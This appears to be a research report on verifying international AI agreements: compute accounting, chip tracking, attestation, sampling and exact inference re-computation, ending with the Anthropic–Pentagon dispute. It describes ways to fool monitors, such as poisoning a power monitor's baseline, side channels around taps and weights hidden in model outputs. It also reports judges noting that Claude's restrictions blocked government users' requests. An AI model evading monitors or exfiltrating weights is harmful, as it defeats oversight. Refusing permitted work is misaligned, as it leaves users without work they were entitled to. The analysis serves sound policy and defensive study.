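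The other task is to show that no large undeclared use exists. Such use could occur at a known data centre whose owner has not reported all its activity, or at a hidden one. Baker and colleagues adapted this scheme from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that a country's nuclear declarations are both correct and complete.

The weakest check limits the whole scheme, because a violator can choose how to cheat. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, a sensible violator would build a hidden data centre. A violator could also cheat a little in each place, so that no single violation counted as large.

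### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent kinds of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle cover both tasks on its own, and they would back each other up.

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip runs only approved system software and keeps a signed record of its work | Shows the computation itself | Attackers may break it, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
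| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declaration | Can be added to existing chips | The best versions need redesigned networking equipment |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, while trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Imprecise |
| Whistleblowers | Staff can report violations in private | Nearly ready to use | Fails if the accomplices are few and loyal |
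| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Fails if staff lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepts and hacking | Needs no cooperation from the other side | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The chip's own security features would give the clearest view of its computing, but they have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of such governance mechanisms.

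Network taps do not rely on the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording digital fingerprints of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The owner would later have to show that the declared work matches the fingerprints. This could expose undeclared work at a known site, but it does not address hidden sites or determine whether the declared work is allowed.

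The three layers that depend on people are the easiest to start with. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. The developers' papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini name 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors respectively. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting informants by sending relevant employees on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control, so that nobody can tell which visitor reported something. But a military unit needs far fewer people to use a finished model than the developer needed to build it, and they may all have security clearances. Automation will also reduce the number of witnesses.

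None of the technical layers is ready to stop a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around them until research makes substantial progress. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree widely about verification hardware that rival states could rely on. Optimists expect production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible.

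### Tracking chips and ruling out large training runs

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concentrate on the narrower problem of showing that nobody is carrying out a large training run. They begin by finding the chips, and would rather follow them from the factory than search for secret data centres, because a data centre can look like any other industrial building and developers are learning to spread training over several sites.

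Owners would register their chips, and inspectors would count them, check the identity of a random sample and install cameras to make sure none were removed. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Millions of older chips are already in use, and nobody has a complete list of them.

Inspectors who count chips may also be shown fakes. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe the American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege a scheme that sent servers to China and left dummies with copied labels and serial numbers for inspectors to find. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the machines work. They also suggest asking owners at short notice to send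 back particular chips, which a smuggler could not do.

Small secret data centres are likely to remain a problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects inspectors to know about large clusters, but warns that violators might use these smaller sites instead.

Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to rule out a large training run on the chips that inspectors can find. Inspectors could re-run samples of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust. They could also limit the connections between chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a much smaller group can answer text requests and only needs to pass text in and out. An agreement could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cabling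 without seeing any code. However, slow connections might also hamper legitimate work with images and video, and better methods of distributed training could defeat the limit.

A third method is to record the electrical pattern of permitted work while an inspector watches, then look for departures from it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one Nvidia H200 chip running a small model. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of activity with a probe on the power supply and trained a statistical model to recognise inference and idling. The statistical model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8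 hours of permitted work.

The monitor is vulnerable to an operator who can tamper with its reference recording, the 340 stretches of permitted work that set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to that recording, the monitor completely missed one of the disguised training runs and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

These methods treat inference as permitted. That makes sense for a limit on training, but a military headquarters that uses a shared model is also doing inference. The monitor in Kimpson's test had no basis for flagging a request for an air-strike plan, because the chip would be doing permitted work. Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring all inference is difficult. Their most promising idea is to prevent a model's weights from leaving a data centre, and then to monitor that data centre closely.

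Special chips will not solve this either. Scher and Thiergart suggest chips that can run models but are very bad at training them. MIRI, where they work, notes in its *Summary* of their paper that the market for inference chips has grown since 2024, but that a determined government might still be able to train on the current ones. Even a chip that could only do inference would be fully capable of handling military requests.

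### A month at one data centre

The basic formula for compute accounting is short:

computing done = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips running for 30 days has 7.2 million chip-hours available. If the declared work explains 7.1 million of them, the inspector is left with 100,000 unexplained chip-hours, or 1.4 per cent of the total. This is equal to about 139 chips running for all 30 days on unknown work.

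If each chip has a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a utilisation of 40 per cent, the missing hours amount to

100,000 × 3,600 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about 700 times as much computing as this site's monthly gap, so the gap is too small to hide one. Even using the whole data centre, the run would take almost ten months. But a country with 60 such sites, each with the same gap every month, could carry out 10<sup>26</sup> operations within those gaps in about a year, if its engineers could train one model across all the sites.

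The calculation is also very sensitive to utilisation, which Baker and colleagues say can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the work and the equipment. If the owner's engineers secretly reach 44 per cent instead of 40, they finish the declared work in 6.45 million chip-hours, and the real gap is about 745,000 hours, more than seven times what the inspector thinks. Conversely, an honest owner might manage only 36 per cent. The inspector could then explain only 6.48 million of the hours, and the remaining 720,000 would look suspicious even though the chips did only permitted work all month.

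Baker and colleagues would set the assumed utilisation at the best level that owners can achieve in practice, and offer honest owners technical help to reach it. Repeated calculations are another difficulty, because chips often redo parts of a calculation during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared as 10<sup>25</sup> operations that took 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. An owner who falsely claimed to have repeated that much work could hide about 35 times the gap in the example.

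The same 100,000 missing chip-hours could matter much more if someone used them for inference. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, the chips could write 36 million analyses of 10,000 tokens each in that time, or 1.2 million a day. A gap too small to matter for training a large model could therefore supply a military headquarters with more analyses than its officers could read.

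If the data centre recorded an army's requests as ordinary inference, an inspector could account for every chip-hour and still miss all of the military work.

### Which limits accounting can support

Compute accounting is best suited to a limit on total capacity. Baker and colleagues point out that if an agreement capped the computing each country could own, inspectors would only have to confirm the declared total and look for large hidden clusters. They would not need to know what anyone used the chips for. The cap would affect hospitals as well as armies, which makes it easier to check but harder for countries to accept.

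Accounting can also support a ban on training runs above a certain size, provided that the unexplained computing hours at all sites add up to far fewer than such a run would need. The ban could keep an army from having a more capable model than the agreement allows. The size limit would need regular revision as algorithms improve.

Accounting for computing is much less useful against military fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for every token of text, so fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens would take about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. The gap in the example is more than 300 times that amount.

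Accounting for computing provides almost no evidence of compliance with most limits on use. Cloud companies' records would help a little. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much computing each customer receives, a method they describe as new, relatively invasive and of medium effectiveness. An audit might show that a defence ministry rents 2,000 chips, but not what it does with them.

Baker and colleagues' plan does include a step that could check how a model is used. The owner would store users' requests, a secure computer would test them against the agreed rules, and the inspector would learn only whether they passed. In principle, this could detect forbidden military requests without showing them to a rival. But the owner would have to keep records that might contain classified intelligence. To limit that kind of risk, they consider letting customers with small amounts of data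 vouch for their own compliance, but a military unit with a few thousand requests might qualify.

Forbidden requests may also be rare. If the data centre in the example did nothing but inference, it could answer about 2.6 billion requests of 10,000 tokens in a month. Suppose 26,000 of them, or one in 100,000, asked the model to choose targets. A random sample of 10,000 requests would have a 10 per cent chance of including at least one. The inspector would need a sample of about 300,000 for a 95 per cent chance. A program could test that many, but it would have to distinguish a targeting request from, for example, a question about where to send supplies.

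### Does danger grow with computing?

Limits on computing would help against military AI only if dangerous military systems needed a lot of computing. Baker and colleagues doubt this, because small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. They include military limits, such as restrictions on using weapons data in training, among the rules their methods might verify, but warn that small deployments could go undetected within the error margins of physical sensors.

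In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz suspect that the amount of computing is more closely linked to danger in military AI than in AI generally. They propose that researchers test this by measuring how extra computing affects autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. If the link held, the researchers would build a tamper-resistant system to monitor the computing used for military AI in every participating country.

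Nobody has run those tests, and the answer probably differs between the three. The hypothesis is plausible for strategic planning, which draws on the broad abilities that large training runs have produced. It is least plausible for a weapon that only has to recognise a tank, since a small model on a cheap chip might do that well enough to be dangerous. A military headquarters that borrows a civilian model is an even harder case. Training the model may have taken an enormous amount of computing, but the developer did that for civilian reasons, and the military's own share could be tiny.

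### When monitoring looks like spying

Inspectors could reduce some of these errors with more data, but the data would also reveal information that the agreement was not meant to disclose. In the data centre example, an inspector who does not know whether the gap is 100,000 hours or 745,000 will ask for better figures on utilisation. Those figures show how efficiently the other side trains its models, which is among its most valuable commercial secrets.

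Daley argues that this can become a feedback loop. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance, mainly to avoid surprising each other. Even brief reports of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, especially if an analyst combined the reports with satellite images and hiring records. The inspected country must also consider what future AI systems could infer from data its rival has stored.

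The country fears such inferences, so it releases less data, which leaves its rival less sure of compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital then use the doubt to demand more intrusive checks, and the fear of spying grows. Better analytical tools may speed up this cycle, because a tool that detects more violations can also extract more secrets. Daley concludes that a stronger monitor can make agreement harder to reach.

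During the Cold War, scientists found that a country could muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. How well this would work in practice depended on the geology and the construction, and opponents of a full test ban stressed the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. This history supports Daley's point that politicians can exploit technical doubt. His argument that better instruments make agreement harder is plausible, but this history is not direct evidence for it, and it has no clear test case.

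Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. Inspectors should learn whether the country is complying and as little else as possible, and the country should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. American inspectors came close to this when they used a neutron detector on Soviet missiles to answer a narrow question, and both sides recorded the reading. Daley says that researchers have measured and reduced leaks of extra information in six limited verification tasks, but that nobody knows whether this would work for a whole inspection system facing a hostile government.

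Daley also wants a jointly trusted panel to test suspected ways of cheating under assumptions agreed in advance. The panel would publish its conclusions and margins of error, but not details that would help violators. He wants technical teams from both sides to begin testing equipment together before their governments fix their positions. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, but took two decades. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, and he expects his measures to slow the loop but not end it.

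Speed also matters in monitoring, because inspectors who discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model can no longer prevent it. Daley therefore wants checks during training and a quick procedure to challenge suspicious activity.

### The case against counting and capping

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, whereas AI is a general capability that countries build from chips, electricity and skilled people. The same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email with "no inspectable change in inventory". They say that Claude wrote most of the section making this argument, based on a conversation with one of them.

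The argument is correct about the use of a shared model, as the 36 million analyses illustrate. But Dodge and Hochberg go too far in saying that even chip-hours are not amenable to inspections or ceilings. Chips are physical objects that someone has to make, ship and supply with power, and cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour. The estimates have large errors, but a 10<sup>26</sup> training run is large enough to show up despite them.

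Their political objection is harder to answer. They expect China to cheat while American law holds the United States to its promises, and they think any general limit would hurt the leading country most. Compute accounting could expose some kinds of cheating, but it could not make either government act on what inspectors found.

Dodge and Hochberg recommend strict export controls on chips, chipmaking tools, software and cloud access, rather than a treaty. They admit that smugglers and foreign customers get around the current controls. To enforce stricter ones, American officials would have to know how many advanced chips exist, who has them and which have gone missing. A treaty that capped each country's computing would require much the same information.

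## Attesting which model runs where

Chip-hour accounts can show how much work a data centre did, but not which model did it. Verifying an agreement that allows some models and bans others, or that keeps models off certain machines, requires evidence about the model itself. Attestation provides this evidence by having a machine's hardware produce a signed statement of which software or model ran on it.

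Most attestation depends on a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor that even the machine's own operating system cannot read or change. Phones already use one to protect fingerprint checks and secret keys, according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), and cloud companies sell access to larger ones as "confidential computing". The usual procedure has four steps:

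1. The manufacturer places a secret key in the chip and vouches for the public key that matches it.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software and weights it loads.
3. The verifier sends a new random number. The chip signs the hash together with this number, so the operator cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the random number is hers, and that the hash is on a list of approved models and software.

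*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the design of the protected area, an up-to-date list and trust in the manufacturer's keys. Trust in the keys is the hardest of these for rival states. A Chinese inspector would have to believe that an American chip maker had not helped Washington forge signatures, and an American inspector would have to believe the same of a Chinese chip maker and Beijing. Manufacturers also generally do not design today's secure hardware to resist a state that owns the machine.

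### What a valid report leaves open

A valid attestation report shows which model and code a machine loaded and when, but not who then sent requests to the model or for what purpose. A hospital and a military headquarters running the same approved model would produce equally valid reports, so a valid report is not evidence for or against military use (its likelihood ratio is 1).

Attestation is better suited to limits on where a model may run. An agreement could require every computer that controls nuclear forces to attest that it runs only approved software, with no general-purpose model. The attestation key identifies a chip but not its location, so inspectors would also have to visit the site or measure how long the chip takes to reply to signals. They would still need a complete list of these computers.

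The list of approved models is also hard to maintain because users often compress a model's weights to fit cheaper machines, which changes the hash. The developer's signature on the original weights then can't verify the copy that runs. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) recommends that whoever compresses a model should sign a record of the original weights, settings and software used. Anyone could then repeat the compression and compare hashes, as long as the same inputs always gave the same file. In llama.cpp, popular software for running models on ordinary computers, one compiler setting made the files identical on the machines tested, but it was still not the default in September 2026.

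### Checking without a shared chip

Rival states could avoid having to trust each other's chips by not relying on the AI chip's signature. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) sets out a way to do this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it as a working paper on 23 June 2026, and Cankaya also posted a forum draft asking readers to point out mistakes. Nobody has built the whole system.

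The draft assumes that the host government and all its companies may work together to cheat, and that the inspecting government and its companies may work together to steal secrets. Its example rules include lists of approved models and forbidden uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch is the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose. This is also the main difficulty with a shared model.

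The system would work as follows:

1. **Capture.** Network taps copy all the traffic entering and leaving a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips and send out only its hashes.
2. **Commitment.** Both governments store the hashes. The host keeps the traffic itself, with an index showing which hashes belong to which request.
3. **Challenge.** The inspecting government picks hashes at random, and the host must produce the traffic behind them.
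4. **Re-computation.** The traffic goes to an air-gapped facility, one with no connection to outside networks, inside the host's data centre. It contains at least three sets of computers: one that the host trusts, one that the inspecting government trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each set runs the model again on the recorded request and compares the answers.
5. **Screening.** The computers check that the model is on the approved list and look for signs of a forbidden use.
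6. **Release.** If the computers agree, a brief verdict leaves the facility, and both governments see it.

The hashes commit the host to its records in advance. If the host later edits a request about air strikes to look like one about payroll, the edited version will not match the stored hash. Challenge inspections for AI would need this kind of record. The taps also cover requests that the host would rather not log, as long as no traffic can bypass the taps.

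A host could try to send data past the taps by radio, by sound or through the power lines, so Cankaya proposes guards, sensors, filters and jamming. These are meant to keep any hidden channel below a few thousand bits a second, because blocking it completely is much harder.

The system copies signals with glass fibre splitters, which both sides can examine under a microscope. Cankaya prefers these to a jointly designed chip because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemistry of its silicon, without adding any circuitry. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

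The taps could not by themselves show what was in a machine's memory. Inspectors could optionally fill all the memory with random data and ask for randomly chosen pieces of it. A machine that had kept a hidden model would have no room for some of the data and would have to fetch it from elsewhere. Reading from local memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can reliably detect this delay between servers.

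The draft sets a target cost of less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent, with installation in weeks or months. Nobody has measured the actual cost or installation time. One reader objected that the scheme fails if a government can build data centres without the other side knowing. Cankaya agreed and called this an important problem outside the draft's scope, so the taps would have to be used alongside chip tracking.

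An army's more basic objection would be that a rival's computer would read its requests, even if only inside a sealed facility. Cankaya accepts that a leak of a few bits could matter there. A computer rigged to leak information could reveal one bit by giving a wrong answer, which would block the verdict. The two governments would therefore have to agree in advance how many such faults to tolerate before investigating.

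### How many records to check

Random sampling keeps the cost of checking down. If a fraction *f* of the records break the rules, the chance that one randomly chosen record is clean is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 0.1 per cent of records break the rules and inspectors check 3,000 at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 95 per cent. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 3,000 checks work about as well for a billion requests as for a million.

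| Records checked | 1% break the rules | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 30,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 300,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

Cankaya's argument for sampling assumes a covert adversary, a state that cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. Such a state will comply if the chance of detection multiplied by what it would lose if caught exceeds what it hopes to gain. Sampling works well against large-scale cheating. But if an army hides one forbidden request a day among a million permitted ones, inspectors making 3,000 checks a day have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it on any given day and about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one over a year. The army's planned operation might be over by then.

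The formula also holds only if the checker recognises every violation it examines. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of success with 3,000 checks falls from 95 to 78 per cent, and inspectors need about 6,000 checks to restore the 95 per cent chance.

False alarms are a more serious problem. If the checker wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent records, the 3,000 checks will produce about 30 false alarms and at most three real violations. Two readers of the draft argued that a cheating state could exploit this, because inspectors who keep investigating innocent requests will learn to ignore the alarms. Cankaya recognises that it may be hard to tell cheating from a technical fault, and wants both governments to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations.

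The objection is much stronger for forbidden uses than for forbidden models. A computer can settle whether a model is on a list by comparing hashes. Deciding whether a request serves a forbidden purpose takes judgement, which Cankaya would leave largely to other AI models, and those make mistakes. The system could therefore enforce an approved list fairly well but remain weak at enforcing limits on use, which matter most for a shared model.

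### Repeating a model's work exactly

The fourth step requires one computer to reproduce another's answer, which is difficult because AI chips round numbers as they add them. Suppose a chip keeps three significant figures. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the chip adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Running a model involves a vast number of additions, and their order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. A host that had secretly changed something could blame rounding for the difference in answers.

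Models also choose each token partly at random. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) removed most of this variation by giving the provider and the checker the same seed, a number that fixes the random choices. More than 98 per cent of tokens then matched, and they used the remaining mismatches to judge whether the provider had run the model as claimed.

The tests covered three open models, with 8 to 30 billion weights, in nine set-ups each. One set-up was the reference, four were legitimate variations, such as a different chip, and four were incorrect, such as one with compressed weights. Each set-up produced about a million tokens. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the method detected heavily compressed weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, less than a page of text. The provider has no extra work to do, because the checker needs only the requests, the answers and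 the seed. A second method needed just two tokens, but the provider had to record small summaries of the model's internal state.

The results were weaker when the checker used a different type of chip from the provider. For the largest model, the standard score could not distinguish the smallest changes from ordinary rounding differences, although other ways of combining the scores helped. The main set-ups did not include a fine-tuned version of the model, the substitute an army would be most likely to use.

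*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach to look for stolen weights hidden in a model's ordinary answers. This is relevant to Scher and Thiergart's idea of keeping a model's weights inside one closely monitored data centre. On a model with 30 billion weights, the method cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of what it would otherwise be. In the paper's example, stealing a large model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper's summary gives the false-positive rate as below 1 per cent, while the main text gives 0.01 per cent. The difference would matter greatly to anyone investigating the alarms. The two studies share four authors, so they are not fully independent.

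A more recent test dispenses with statistics. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most inference software gives exactly the same result every time if the conditions are the same. The exceptions came from certain routines for compressed weights, in which parts of the chip race to add their results first. For everything else, the host has to record five things:

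- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how the model is divided among chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chip processed together at each step

Only the last changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step.

Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. It reproduced the intermediate results of a small model exactly, including 71 million values in one part of the test. An inspector could therefore check the work without owning the same chips. For a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, checking 3,200 requests a day would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone. Imitating the chip's rounding as well would take at least ten times as many.

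The test covered only inference on Nvidia chips. The imitation does not yet handle models that use only some of their weights for each token, as most leading models do, although Cankaya expects it to extend to them. One reader of the system proposal objected that exact repetition would force a host to freeze all its software. After Cankaya cited these results, the reader withdrew the objection for inference but not for training. Inference matters more for a limit on how armies use finished models.

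*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports that errors in less exact checks grew with the length of the calculation that the checker repeated, and that more precise number formats reduced them by a factor of at least 1,000. Running everything inside a protected area is another option, but it is slow. *Attestable Audits* (2025) ran safety tests on a model this way using ordinary processors, and estimated that a finished version on suitable AI chips might still have about five times the normal overhead.

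Cryptography may eventually make the sealed facility unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof lets a host show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. One system takes 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. In *A System Overview*, Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rules. Such proofs do not yet reproduce the chips' rounding exactly, and they would still need a program that could recognise a forbidden purpose.

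### Guarantees built into chips

In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) take the opposite approach to Cankaya and put the checking in the chip's own package. A second processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure would monitor the AI chip. It could report on the chip's work or block forbidden jobs.

Enforcement would let governments make promises about the future. The chips would accept new rules only if all or a large share of the participating states had signed them, so no government could suddenly drop the rules on its own. The chips could also block any model outside an approved set. Military data centres could stay cut off from outside networks and release only short statements of compliance.

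So that rivals can trust the second processor, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two in each device, one from each bloc. Both would have to agree before anything left the device. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every 1,000 and a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Aarne and Petrie also raise the possibility of chips that detect military use and lock themselves. They call the idea speculative and say it is difficult to design a chip that can detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. They make the same point about computer security, where a search for weaknesses in a network can help either its defender or an attacker. The harm depends on how someone uses the results, which the chip cannot reliably observe.

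Time is another obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough chips. It argues that the mechanisms need not be unbreakable, as long as inspectors can tell when someone has tampered with them. This standard is more realistic, but it requires inspectors to have regular access to the chips.

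### A jointly trusted data centre

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) combine parts of both approaches in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Hashes of a host's work could come from the confidential computing features that some AI chips already have, from special hardware in the network, or from both, in which case a cheater would have to defeat two separate systems. They think the network hardware could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, because it can use older, simpler chips that both sides can inspect.

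Their plan differs from Cankaya's mainly in where the checking happens. The host would send encrypted records to a neutral data centre, probably in a third country, which both sides would build, guard and monitor together. Nothing could enter or leave without the consent of both, and each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers if it feared a break-in. The neutral centre avoids putting a rival's computers inside the host's building, but the host has to send its secrets abroad. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that such a centre faces security problems with no publicly known solution, and consider its feasibility a central question for the field.

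The checks could cover only rules that a computer can apply to digital records. They could not fully cover a model that uses outside tools such as the internet, because data could leave through those tools. This gap is serious because models now often work as agents, and a military planning system would probably connect to many databases and programs.

Harack and colleagues make two suggestions for armed forces. One is to delay the checks, so that inspectors examine requests only once the requests have lost some of their military value. The other is to put AI chips in a standard shipping container, inspect it and seal it, and then let the army move it to a secret location while it continues to send proof of compliance. A rival might still locate the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and noting when its sensors registered the shock. Harack and colleagues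 suggest shielding and less precise sensors, and describe the idea as highly speculative.

Overall, they judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years.

### Drones and other devices in the field

Attestation is easier in a data centre, a large building that stays in one place and has guards, cables and a steady power supply. Edge deployment, which means running a model on a device in the field such as a drone, removes most of these advantages. An army may have thousands of drones and will not want a rival to know where they are. Sending regular attestation reports could reveal a drone's position, and a drone could not send them if its radio were jammed.

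Harack and colleagues divide the life of such a device into developing the model, installing it in the hardware and using it. Inspectors can examine the first stage in a data centre, but the other two involve the weapon itself. To prove, for example, that the AI in a drone cannot fire its weapon, a state would have to show the drone's design to an inspector or a neutral party, who might also need to examine every drone of that type. The inspection would probably reveal much about the weapon that is unrelated to the agreement, so Harack and colleagues doubt that states would accept it.

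Aarne and Petrie consider whether built-in guarantees could help, such as a drone chip that requires a person's approval before an attack. They do not solve the problem that an army could replace the chip with an unrestricted one when war began. Mechanics could in principle have undone the B-1B conversions too, but they would have had to work on each aircraft, and the aircraft were large and easy to count. Swapping a chip in a small drone could be much quicker. An army could also take over a fleet of civilian delivery drones whose chips the agreement had never covered.

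## Claude and GPT models on the Pentagon's classified networks

Attestation can prove which model a machine ran, but not what people asked it to do. The company that supplies the model may be better able to find out, because it writes the terms of use and might have access to the requests. In 2026 two American suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI, described what they could see when the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) used their models on classified networks.

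Anthropic barred its Claude models from mass surveillance of Americans and from fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced much the same limits for its GPT models and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Anthropic told a court that it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, while OpenAI said its arrangement would let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon kept to OpenAI's limits.

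### The demand for any lawful use

Claude has run on classified American networks since June 2024, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. As of January 2026, the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while those two restrictions were in force.

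The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He supported partly autonomous weapons and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be essential, but judged current models too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed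 picture of anyone's life.

The Pentagon held that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use a tool within the law. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, wrote in a 2 March memo that Anthropic's terms would constrain the Pentagon more than the law does. He also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, and said it had asked for a role in approving operational decisions. Anthropic denies asking for such a role in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier who keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty about an essential military tool.

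None of this shows that the Pentagon planned to do either of the things Anthropic had barred. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reports that officials considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use the company's models for it.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon formally applied the label in early March under two laws that each let it exclude suppliers whose products might expose its systems to sabotage or tampering. Anthropic challenged the two decisions in different courts.

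### Two rulings on the label

In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one of the designations on 27 August. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had acted arbitrarily. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

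On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority worried an over-restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges found no retaliation, because in their view the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential.

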